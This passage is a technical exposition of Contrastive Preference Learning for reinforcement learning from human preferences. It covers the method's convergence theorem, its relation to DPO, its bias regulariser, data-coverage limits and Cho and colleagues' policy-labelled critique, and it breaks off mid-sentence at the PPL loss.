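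The loss affects both steps of a segment equally because a single label can't show which action led to the preference. If the labeller liked only the first movement, the second still becomes more likely. CPL relies on other comparisons to correct this. If an action appears equally often in preferred and rejected segments, the loss raises its probability in some comparisons and lowers it in others, while it mostly raises the probability of a good action. If both segments contain the same action in the same state, and $\gamma = 1$, the two effects cancel within that comparison.

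### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function consistent if it is the optimal advantage for at least one reward function. The values in the earlier example, 0, −1 and −2, were not consistent, but the advantage function that CPL learns always is.

Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and define a reward $r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s)$. Another policy $\mu$ then achieves, under the maximum-entropy objective,

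$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t) - \alpha \log \mu(a_t|s_t)\big] = -\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\big].$$

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the total is at most zero, and it equals zero only if $\mu$ matches $\pi$ in every state $\mu$ visits. So $\pi$ is optimal for this reward, and every state has a value of zero. The optimal advantage then equals the reward, $\alpha \log \pi(a|s)$, which is the function CPL uses.

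With $\alpha = 1$ and action probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. For a policy that uses these probabilities, the entropy bonus offsets the rewards exactly, so the average total is 0 per step. A policy that always takes the likelier action gets −0.22 per step and no bonus. A policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5 has a larger entropy bonus but takes the lower-reward action more often, so its average total is also −0.22 per step.

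Many other rewards lead to the same policy. Cho and colleagues describe all of them: a reward makes $\pi$ optimal exactly when it has the form

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + \beta(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\beta(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ is any function of the state. The function $\beta$ turns out to be $V^*$, and it cancels when the advantage subtracts $V^*$ from $Q^*$. Preferences based on regret can't reveal $\beta$, but a learner that only wants the policy doesn't need it.

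Hejna and colleagues conclude that CPL learns the optimal policy for some reward however little data it has. This guarantee is true but weak. An untrained policy that picks actions uniformly is optimal for a constant reward, and a policy that keeps knocking the gripper off the handle is optimal for a reward that favors doing so. Consistency only rules out advantage functions that don't correspond to any reward, so CPL depends entirely on the labels to find the right one.

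Action probabilities must sum to one, so the same number cannot be added to every log-probability. This fixes the constant that ordinary reward fitting leaves undetermined. But the sum covers all possible actions, including those missing from the data, so a finite dataset can still have many equally good solutions. Hejna and colleagues add the bias regulariser $\lambda$ to choose among them.

### What unlimited comparisons would recover

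The main theoretical result about CPL is a convergence theorem: under ideal conditions, minimising the loss recovers the labeller's optimal policy $\pi^*$. Stated in full, the conditions are:

- The supply of comparisons is unlimited, so the data show how often the labeller prefers each segment of a pair, and not just one answer.
- The comparisons cover every pair of segments of the chosen length that the environment allows.
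- The labels follow the regret model exactly, including its logistic noise, and the loss uses the labeller's own $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.
- The policy network can represent $\pi^*$, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

The theorem requires noise in the labels because a labeller who always prefers the better action does not reveal how much better it is. In a one-state example from Hejna and colleagues, if every label favours the same action, the loss pushes its probability to 1 and the advantages of the alternatives towards minus infinity. The identifiability proof of Knox and colleagues does not require noise because it guarantees recovery of only the set of optimal actions, while CPL's theorem guarantees recovery of their exact probabilities.

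The last condition is partly an assumption. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, so it has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. But training adjusts the network's weights, and the loss is generally not convex in those.

The argument for the theorem starts from the fact that the average loss on a pair is lowest when the policy's preference probability equals the labeller's. This minimum is above zero. If the labeller prefers one segment two times out of three, for example, it is 0.637. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, all the probabilities match, so the gap between the scores of any two segments is the same under $\pi_\theta$ as under $\pi^*$.

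Now take two segments that are identical except for the last action, which is $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. Both take place in the same final state $s$. Every earlier term cancels, leaving

$$\alpha w \big(\log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \log \pi_\theta(b|s)\big) = \alpha w \big(\log \pi^*(a|s) - \log \pi^*(b|s)\big),$$

where $w$ is the discount on the last step. Dividing by $\alpha w$ shows that the two policies give $a$ and $b$ the same ratio of probabilities. This holds for every pair of actions in the state, and both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the policies are equal there.

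Suppose two recordings of the drawer task differ only in their last action, which is a pull in one and a sideways jerk in the other. If the labeller prefers the pull 75% of the time, and $\alpha = w = 1$, the pull must be three times as likely as the jerk. If these are the only two possible actions, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

Some states may occur only near the start of a task, where no full-length segment can end. We can cover these states by working backwards. Once the policy is correct in every state that can come last in a segment, the terms for those states match and cancel, and the same reasoning applies to the second-to-last action.

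### A gap in the published proof

Hejna and colleagues prove the theorem differently, and one step appears to work only when $\gamma = 1$. They set $\alpha = 1$, write the matching condition as an equation between products of exponentiated scores, and sum both sides over the last action of one segment. They then use $\sum_a e^{A^*(s,a)} = 1$ to remove that action. But the last advantage in a discounted score has a weight $w$, so the sum they need is $\sum_a e^{wA^*(s,a)}$, which generally isn't 1.

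With 64-step segments and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last weight in the paper's numbering is about 0.53. If the final state's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 under the optimal policy and 0.5 and 0.5 under the learned policy, the sums are 1.31 and 1.38, so they don't cancel from the equation either. The ICLR 2024 version contains the same step.

The theorem still holds, because raising both sides of the equation to the power $1/w$ before summing restores the missing weight, and the argument based on the last action does not use the sum. The gap also does not affect the experiments, where Hejna and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ for CPL.

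### Who has to make the recordings?

The theorem does not require a particular behaviour policy. The segments can come from a novice, a random program or a mixture of sources, as long as they cover the possibilities and the labels follow $A^*$. Data from an expert alone could even be worse. If the expert always pulls the handle when the gripper is in place, no segment shows a jerk, so the data contains no comparison between a jerk and a pull.

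Full coverage is a very strong requirement. With two actions per step in a deterministic environment, a single starting state leads to $2^{64}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) different 64-step segments. The argument above requires far fewer comparisons, only enough to link the actions in each state. Even that is impossible when states and actions are continuous, so in practice the network has to generalise between similar ones.

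The theorem also takes the labels as given. Cho and colleagues object, as discussed below, that labels may depend on who made the recording, in which case it would be wrong to treat them as sums of $A^*$.

### Direct preference optimisation as the one-step case

A few months before CPL, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) used a similar substitution to train language models. Rafailov also worked on CPL and proposed its link between advantages and log-probabilities. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a labeller sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and picks the better one. DPO treats a whole response as a single action.

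CPL reduces to DPO when each segment is one step long and both segments start from the same state, the prompt. The task ends after the response, so there is no future value, and the advantage is $A^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$. Both responses share the term $V^*(x)$, which cancels from the preference formula and leaves only the rewards. Regret and partial return therefore make the same predictions here, and DPO works under either preference model.

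Second, replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model before preference training. The term $-\alpha \log \pi(y|x)$ in the objective becomes $-\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. The earlier derivation goes through with this change and gives

$$A^*(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

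Substituting this into the preference formula produces the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}\right)}\right].$$

The reference policy can change which response scores higher. Suppose training has raised the probability of one response from 0.02 to 0.04 and left another at 0.10. With $\alpha = 1$, DPO scores them at 0.69 and 0, so it predicts that the labeller prefers the first response two times out of three. Plain CPL uses only the current probabilities, so it gives the second response the higher score.

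The gradient has the same form as before, with a weight that is largest when the policy ranks a pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones could make the language model degenerate.

The choice of regret becomes important with longer segments. If labellers judged by partial return, the score would be a sum of rewards, each containing the unknown terms in $\beta$. In a deterministic, undiscounted task, these terms add up to $\beta(s_1) - \beta(s_{k+1})$, the value of the first state minus the value of the state that follows the segment. They don't cancel between segments that start or end in different places, so a learner would have to estimate them. Kim, Cho and colleagues make the same point about multi-step reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large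 Language Models* (2026), where $\beta$ affects how a reward-based method judges an unfinished solution. Regret has no such term, so CPL can score any segment using the policy alone.

Hejna and colleagues also keep the reference policy for segments of many steps, which gives a multi-step version of DPO. They tried it on the robot tasks with a behaviour-cloned policy as the reference. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) introduces CPL in this form.

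### Rankings

A labeller may rank several segments instead of comparing two. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the segments, then the best of those left, and so on. If $\sigma^1$ is the top segment and $\sigma^K$ the bottom one, the CPL loss for the ranking is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{S_\theta(\sigma^j)}}.$$

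Suppose a third segment in the worked example counts for 0.10, and the labeller ranks the three from best to worst as 0.40, 0.20, 0.10. The probability of this ranking is 0.40/0.70 × 0.20/0.30 = 0.38, and the loss is 0.965.

Each term in the sum has the form of InfoNCE, a loss that trains a network to pick one positive example out of a set of negatives. Here the positive example is a segment and the negatives are all the segments ranked below it. Such losses are called contrastive, which gives CPL its name. Hejna and colleagues hoped that CPL would scale to large networks and datasets as well as other contrastive methods have.

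### Squared distances for a robot arm

For continuous actions, $\pi(a|s)$ is a probability density. The networks in the robot arm experiments output a preferred movement $\mu_\theta(s)$, and the policy is a Gaussian distribution around it with a fixed variance $v$ in every direction. Its log-density is

$$\log \pi_\theta(a|s) = -\frac{\|a - \mu_\theta(s)\|^2}{2v} + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every action, so it cancels between segments of equal length. Hejna and colleagues use the plain squared distance, $-\|a - \mu_\theta(s)\|^2$, which corresponds to $v = 1/2$. With $\gamma = 1$, the score of a segment is then

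$$S_\theta(\sigma) = -\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{k} \|a_t - \mu_\theta(s_t)\|^2.$$

The loss compares how far the policy's actions are from those in the two segments. If the average squared distance over 64 steps is 0.5 for the preferred segment and 1.0 for the rejected one, the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.1$ gives scores of −3.2 and −6.4 and a preference probability of 96%.

This simple policy makes the theorem's condition that the network can represent $\pi^*$ harder to meet. If gripping from above and from below are both good, the optimal policy has two peaks, but a Gaussian has only one and may center on a useless movement in between. Haarnoja and colleagues developed their more flexible policies partly because of this limitation. Fixing the variance also means assuming that missing the ideal movement by a given distance adds the same regret in every state, whether the gripper is in open space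 or about to close on the handle.

Because the loss uses squared distance, each preferred action pulls $\mu_\theta(s)$ towards itself, as in behaviour cloning, and the pull fades as the policy gets close. Each rejected action pushes $\mu_\theta(s)$ away, and moving further away always lowers the loss. The push weakens as the policy becomes more confident about the pair, but by then it may have driven the arm towards movements that appear in no recording.

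## What a finite dataset leaves undetermined

The convergence theorem assumes comparisons that cover every possible pair of segments. With a dataset of ordinary size, many different policies reach the same CPL loss, including some that mostly choose actions that don't appear in the dataset. The choice among them then depends on other parts of the method, such as the starting point of training and a regulariser that favours actions in the dataset.

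### CPL as logistic regression

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and put the log-probability of every state-action pair into one long vector, $\log \pi$. Hejna and colleagues describe the $i$-th comparison by a second vector $x_i$ of the same length. Its entry for a pair $(s,a)$ is $\gamma^t$ if the preferred segment contains that pair at step $t$, $-\gamma^t$ if the rejected segment does, and 0 if neither does. The gap between the two scores is then $\alpha x_i^\top \log \pi$, and the loss becomes

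$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha\, x_i^\top \log \pi)}.$$

This is logistic regression with the log-probabilities as its coefficients.

The comparison vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the policy affects the loss only through the product $X \log \pi$. Adding any vector $u$ in the null space of $X$, where $Xu = 0$, to $\log \pi$ leaves all the score gaps unchanged. For example, if two steps occur only in one preferred segment and $\gamma = 1$, raising the log-probability of one and lowering that of the other by the same amount does not change the loss. The loss is therefore convex but not strictly convex, so a region of policies can share the lowest value.

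This region is large in practice. One of the robot datasets has 2,500 segments of 64 steps, or up to 160,000 different state-action pairs, and labels every pair of segments, which gives about 3.1 million comparisons. But each row of $X$ is the difference between two segments, so at most 2,499 rows can be linearly independent. More labels on the same segments help determine their relative scores, but not how each score divides among the segment's 64 steps.

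Adding $u$ usually gives probabilities that don't sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues show that an unseen action can make up the difference, because its entry is zero in every row of $X$. For example, if the change lowers the total probability of a state's recorded actions from 1 to 0.3, the unseen action gets the remaining 0.7.

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so it has less freedom than a table to set each probability separately. This constraint determines some of what the data leave open, though not necessarily in a good way.

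### Three actions, two of them recorded

Hejna and colleagues illustrate the problem with one state and three actions. The dataset compares only actions 1 and 2. If $c_1$ labels favour action 1 and $c_2$ favour action 2, the loss is lowest when

$$\alpha\big(\log \pi(a_1) - \log \pi(a_2)\big) = \log \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

This condition fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded actions but doesn't constrain the probability of the third. If the labels are evenly split, actions 1 and 2 must be equally likely. The policies [0.5, 0.5, 0] and [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] both satisfy this and have the same average loss of 0.693 per comparison, although 80% of the time the second policy chooses an action that the labeller has never seen.

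More labels on actions 1 and 2 would not help. The data also do not support the first policy any better than the second, since a probability of zero for action 3 implies that its advantage is minus infinity.

### Labels that never conflict

When every label favours action 1, the loss pushes the log-probability of action 2 towards minus infinity, so even the ratio of the recorded actions' probabilities has no finite best value. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss per comparison falls from 0.105 when action 1 is 9 times as likely as action 2 to 0.010 when it is 99 times as likely.

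Most real datasets are closer to this case than to the evenly split one, because they have a single label for each pair of segments. Dense labels amount to a ranking of all the segments, so they are always consistent with one another.

The consequences are worse when the two segments pass through different states. Suppose the gripper is above the handle in the preferred segment and beside it in the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the policy makes the recorded action beside the handle less and less likely. The probability moves to other actions in that state, but no label shows which of them are good. How much probability moves depends partly on when training stops.

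### The bias regulariser

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with another contrastive loss in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Their method compares the policy's average distance from the actions in each segment. If both distances grow by the same amount, their original score doesn't change, so the policy can move away from even the preferred segment without a penalty. They fixed this by multiplying the rejected segment's distance by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, this factor was important for good performance, but its exact value mattered much less.

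Hejna and colleagues adapted the idea to CPL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)} + e^{\lambda S_\theta(\sigma^-)}}\right].$$

The earlier pair of segments, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, has a plain loss of 0.405 when $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. If the policy moves probability to unseen actions and halves both figures, to 0.2 and 0.1, the plain loss doesn't change. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss uses the square root of the rejected segment's probability, and the same shift raises the loss from 0.750 to 0.948.

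In the original pair, the regulariser also increases the gradient's pull towards each preferred action from 0.33 to 0.53 and reduces its push away from each rejected action from 0.33 to 0.26. At $\lambda = 0$, the rejected segments would drop out of the loss, leaving a form of behaviour cloning on the preferred segments.

The paper's Proposition 2 states the effect more generally. If two comparisons have the same plain loss under a fixed policy, the regularised loss is lower for the one whose preferred segment is more likely under that policy. Equal plain losses mean equal score gaps, so in the comparison with the less likely preferred segment, both segments' summed log-probabilities are lower by the same amount, $\delta$. This difference multiplies the ratio $e^{\lambda S_\theta(\sigma^-)}/e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)}$ by $e^{\alpha(1-\lambda)\delta}$, which is greater than 1, so the regularised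 loss is higher.

The same algebra applies in training, where the data are fixed and the policy varies, although the proposition fixes the policy and varies the data. If two policies have the same score gap on every comparison, the regularised loss is lower for the one that makes the recorded segments more likely. In the three-action example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.881 for the policy [0.5, 0.5, 0] and 1.426 for [0.1, 0.1, 0.8].

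### Recorded actions are not always good ones

The regulariser favours recorded actions whether or not they are good. Suppose actions 1 and 2 both have a hidden reward of 0, so the labels are evenly split whatever the reward of action 3. The table shows each policy's expected reward plus entropy bonus, with $\alpha = 1$, for two possible rewards of action 3.

| Policy | Action 3 has reward 2.08 | Action 3 has reward −5 |
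|---|---:|---:|
| [0.5, 0.5, 0] | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] | 2.30 | −3.36 |

The dataset is the same in both cases. Choosing [0.5, 0.5, 0] sensibly avoids the large loss, but it gives up the optimal policy in the first case. This choice gives up the most when the data are poor. If every recording shows the arm missing the handle, a grip that works is an unseen action, and the regulariser discourages it as much as it discourages a dangerous movement.

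It doesn't fully solve the earlier problem with rejected segments either. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the loss still falls as a rejected action becomes less likely. If a state appears only in rejected segments, the regularised loss therefore pushes the policy towards unseen actions there, though less strongly.

The regulariser can also change the solution when the data are sufficient. In the earlier example of a labeller who prefers the pull to the jerk 75% of the time, plain CPL gives the pull its optimal probability of 0.75, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss is lowest at about 0.77. The difference is small here, but it means the convergence theorem applies to the plain loss and not to the version used in the main experiments.

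### Starting from a cloned policy, or staying near one

Before training with the CPL loss, Hejna and colleagues usually pretrained the policy by behaviour cloning on all the segments, both preferred and rejected. The gradient has no component in directions that leave the loss unchanged, so the starting policy helps determine what the labels do not. In the three-action example with evenly split labels, plain CPL leaves both a cloned policy of [0.45, 0.45, 0.10] and a uniform policy unchanged.

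Pretraining helped on some robot tasks and hurt on others. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it helps when unseen actions are likely to do harm. It may hurt on other tasks because the policy starts too close to mediocre behaviour.

They also tried two variants that use cloning during or after pretraining. The first, CPL (BC), replaces $\lambda$ with a cloning penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

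where the average is over the recorded actions and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This does stop the log-probabilities from diverging, because the penalty becomes infinite if any recorded action has zero probability. Suppose the labeller always prefers action 1 to action 2, and both occur equally often in the data. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and one-step segments, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The penalty has made the policy clone the rejected action a quarter of the time.

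The second variant, CPL (KL), is the multi-step form of DPO described earlier. Its cloned reference policy doesn't remove the ambiguity on its own. In the three-action example, it changes the target ratio between actions 1 and 2 but leaves the probability of action 3 undetermined. Hejna and colleagues combined this variant with the bias regulariser, at $\lambda = 0.75$, but chose plain CPL with $\lambda = 0.5$ as their main method because it performed best overall.

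### How much of the action space the data must cover

Theoretical work on this problem mostly concerns language models, where a policy $\pi$ sees one prompt $x$ and chooses one response $y$. The main quantity is coverage, or how well the data represent the responses a policy would give. One measure of coverage is the largest value of $\pi(y|x)/\mu(y|x)$, where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the recorded responses. This value is infinite if $\pi$ sometimes gives a response that $\mu$ never does.

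Methods that learn from rewards can often work with partial coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), for example, assumes only that the data cover the states and actions that the optimal policy reaches. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for learning from preferences, with an algorithm that can compete with any target policy that the data cover. The result extends to comparisons of single actions based on the optimal policy's advantage, a setting close to CPL's preference model, but the guarantee applies to that paper's algorithm rather than to CPL.

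Partial coverage is not enough for DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an example of three responses, only two of which appear in the data. Suppose DPO estimates the rewards of both recorded responses 0.1 too low, with a temperature of 1. Their probabilities then add up to 0.905, so the unseen response gets the remaining 0.095. The reference policy never gives that response, so the KL penalty in DPO's objective is infinite. An online method can avoid this because it samples from its own policy and applies the penalty to the responses it gives.

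Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, but only conjecture that the result extends to other offline contrastive methods. CPL's own three-action example shows that the ambiguity carries over to CPL. The infinite penalty does not carry over, because plain CPL has no reference policy. With bounded rewards, choosing the unseen action can lose a large but finite amount of reward.

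Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a more positive result that applies to some losses without a reference policy, including plain CPL when the segments are single steps from the same state. Their bound on the policy's error requires the data to cover only the best policy, but this condition also depends on what the network can represent. It fails if the network can represent two policies that agree on all the recorded responses but differ on one that the best policy would give. In the three-action example, it fails whenever the optimal policy gives action 3 some probability, though a network that links action 3 to the other two could still satisfy it.

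The bound also worsens as the loss curve becomes flatter, and the logistic loss flattens quickly as the score gap grows. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by training a 770-million-parameter language model to write summaries. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, with or without a reference policy. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries both fell sharply, but those of the rejected summaries fell faster, so the gap kept growing while the model moved probability to summaries outside the dataset.

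A squared loss remained stable in the same experiment, but it may not fully solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation, where further training makes a model worse, for DPO and two related methods, one of which uses a squared loss. The affected models had 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

Song and colleagues show that lowering the probability of both recorded responses can help if the network captures the right similarities between responses, because the lost probability can then move to a better response that isn't in the data. Otherwise, it can move to a worse one.

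Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that, in the worst case, no offline method can shrink the KL divergence between the optimal and learned policies faster than $C/n$. $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the optimal policy. If $C$ is 100 times as large, a learner needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The proof is for one-step choices, so it applies to CPL on one-step segments. An estimator from *Beyond RLHF* (2025), equivalent to DPO without a reference policy, essentially matches this rate, so removing the reference policy doesn't explain why offline learning is slow.

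Longer segments add another difficulty. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives an error bound for learning from preferences over whole trajectories. The bound grows with both task length and the coverage factor for individual states and actions. It doesn't transfer directly to CPL because it assumes that labellers judge by total reward and that the method learns a reward model.

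Collecting new data can avoid much of the problem. Kim and colleagues show that, to reach a target error of $\varepsilon$, an online version of DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$, while an offline learner needs a number proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these factors are about $5C$ and $10{,}000C$. The online method collects each batch of responses with its latest policy, so the data increasingly cover what the optimal policy would do. Cho and colleagues left out the bias regulariser when they tested their own method online, because repeated data collection had already reduced the problem with unseen actions.

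## Does CPL assume that its data are optimal?

The statement that CPL assumes optimal data can mean three different things:

- The optimal policy produced the segments.
- CPL scores every recorded action as though the optimal policy acts from then on.
- The labels follow these scores, apart from the random errors that the Bradley-Terry formula allows.

The convergence theorem assumes that the labels follow the scoring rule, but not that the segments come from the optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues took the recordings for their main experiments from policies that succeeded about half the time.

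Cho and colleagues nevertheless argue that CPL treats its data as optimal. They are right about the scoring rule, but whether it does harm depends on how the labeller judges a segment.

### A different definition of regret

The argument begins with the definition of regret. CPL follows Knox and colleagues, who compare the recorded action with the best one and assume optimal behaviour afterwards in both cases. Cho and colleagues compare the best possible return with what the behaviour policy $\pi$ achieves:

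$$-\text{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

CPL uses $Q^*(s,a)$ where the new definition of regret uses $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. In the drawer example, the sideways jerk has a regret of 0.16 in CPL. Under the new definition, its regret is about 0.36 if the mediocre policy made it, because that policy takes longer to recover. Even a perfect movement has some regret under the new definition if a mediocre policy made it, because the policy will waste time later.

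The two definitions agree when the behaviour policy is optimal. Cho and colleagues conclude that CPL "implicitly treats all trajectories as if they were generated by the optimal policy". This is a fair description of the scoring rule, because CPL's score equals negative regret as they define it only if the behaviour policy acts optimally after each recorded action.

They go further in their conference slides, where they write that CPL's score "assumes all data comes from π*", and in the paper's appendix, where they say CPL assumes that the optimal policy produced all the preferred segments. The theorem requires neither assumption.

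### Likelihood mismatch

When a dataset mixes several behaviour policies, a method can mistake differences between those policies for chance in the environment. Cho and colleagues call this error likelihood mismatch. They illustrate it with a choice between two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Recordings from an optimal policy favour $s_1$, with a score of +20, while those from a weaker policy favour $s_2$, with a score of +10.

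If the dataset names the policy behind each recording, a learner can infer that the weaker policy makes poor use of $s_1$. If the names are missing and the learner assumes that one optimal policy produced every recording, the same choice seems to turn out well sometimes and badly at other times. The learner then attributes the difference to luck and ends up with a distorted picture of the task. Cho and colleagues therefore want every segment to carry a policy label, which records the policy that produced it.

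This account doesn't quite fit CPL, which never estimates how the environment behaves and so has no estimate of luck that could be distorted. CPL treats conflicting labels as mistakes by a labeller choosing between options of similar quality, so it gives the two options similar probabilities.

The conflict also depends on the labeller judging each recording by the results of the policy that produced it. A labeller who judges by $A^*$ favours $s_1$ in both sets of recordings, because an optimal policy would do better from $s_1$.

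### A weak policy and a difficult grip

A small example with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ shows how much this matters. The gripper can either grasp the drawer's handle or nudge the drawer from the side. The nudge is worth 1 and ends the task. The grasp leads to one more choice, between a pull worth 1.85 and a jerk worth 0.

The optimal policy pulls 86% of the time and jerks 14% of the time, which makes the grasp worth 2 with the entropy bonus included. A weak policy always jerks, so the grasp is worth 0 under that policy.

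Each comparison shows a grasp and a nudge by the same policy, and each segment is one action long. First suppose that labels reflect what the behaviour policy goes on to achieve. The labeller then prefers the grasp with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-1)}} = 0.731 \quad\text{(optimal policy)}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0-1)}} = 0.269 \quad\text{(weak policy)}.$$

CPL has no information about which policy made which pair, so it fits the average of the two, weighted by each policy's share of the data. If labels reflect optimal values instead, the labeller prefers the grasp with probability 0.731 in every pair. The table shows the probability of grasping that CPL learns from unlimited labels.

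| Weak policy's share of pairs | Labels reflect the behaviour policy's results | Labels reflect optimal values |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 3/4 | 0.384 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

When the labels depend on the behaviour policy, collecting more of them doesn't help. If each policy supplies half the pairs, the labels look exactly like those from a task where the grasp and the nudge are equally good. Kim and colleagues, who apply the same idea of regret to language models, describe this as different tasks becoming indistinguishable from preference data alone. Once the weak policy supplies more than half the pairs, CPL favours the worse action.

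Nothing in this example is random, so the problem can arise without a random environment. Weak data alone isn't enough to cause it, because in the right-hand column CPL learns the optimal policy even when every recording comes from the weak policy.

### The same recordings with different labels

An experiment by Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, separates the source of the data from the source of the labels. They trained CPL on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The data were 100 random trajectories, and a simulated labeller compared them using the advantages of an imagined policy:

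$$A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a) - V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s).$$

The imagined policy acted as well as it could while making a random move with a fixed probability. When this probability was zero, the labels followed the ordinary optimal advantage, and an agent that always carried out its chosen moves reached an average return of 7.92. When the labeller imagined random moves 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, the same agent's average return was 3.49, 1.71 and 3.47, respectively.

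CPL therefore did well with random recordings when the labels matched its assumption, but its return fell by more than half when they didn't. The labeller treated every segment as if the same policy had produced it, so the experiment doesn't test a mixture of behaviour policies.

### What later mistakes cost

Cho and colleagues' own definition of regret uses $Q^\pi$, which normally requires a reward function. Their Policy Deviation Theorem replaces it with a comparison between two policies.

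The derivation starts from the identity behind CPL, $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s) + \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$. Suppose a policy $\pi$ makes one choice in state $s$, and the optimal policy takes over afterwards. The value of the state is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\big] = V^*(s)-\alpha D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big).$$

Letting $\pi$ choose once therefore costs $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. If $\pi$ stays in control, it pays this cost again in every state it reaches. Adding up the discounted costs after an action $a$ gives the theorem:

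$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{l=1}^{\infty}\gamma^l D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_l)\big)\right],$$

where $s_l$ is the state $l$ steps later. Cho and colleagues call the expectation on the right the sequential forward KL divergence, written $\bar D(\pi\|\pi^*;s,a)$ here. The theorem also holds when the environment is random, because the expectation averages over the states that $\pi$ might reach.

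In the grasping example, the weak policy always jerks, and the optimal policy does so with probability 0.135. The KL divergence is $\log(1/0.135) = 2$, which is how much the grasp loses when the weak policy remains in control. The nudge loses nothing because it ends the task, leaving no later choices.

Cho and colleagues prove the theorem by showing that both sides satisfy the same recursion, which has only one solution. Kim and colleagues extend it to objectives with a reference policy, such as the one behind DPO. The formula keeps the same form because the reference policy cancels from the difference in values.

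Subtracting $V^*(s)$ turns the theorem into a formula for regret:

$$-\text{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a) = \alpha\Big(\log\pi^*(a|s)-\bar D(\pi\|\pi^*;s,a)\Big).$$

The log-probability is CPL's score, and the divergence subtracts the value that the behaviour policy is expected to lose through its later mistakes. The unknown function $\beta$ makes reward-based scores ambiguous, but it cancels here, as it does in CPL.

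### The policy-labelled loss

Cho and colleagues build a method called policy-labelled preference learning (PPL) on this formula. They replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and score a segment $\sigma$ from behaviour policy $\pi$ as

$$S_{\text{PPL}}(\sigma,\pi)=\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)-\bar D(\pi\|\pi_\theta;s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The loss has the same logistic form as before:

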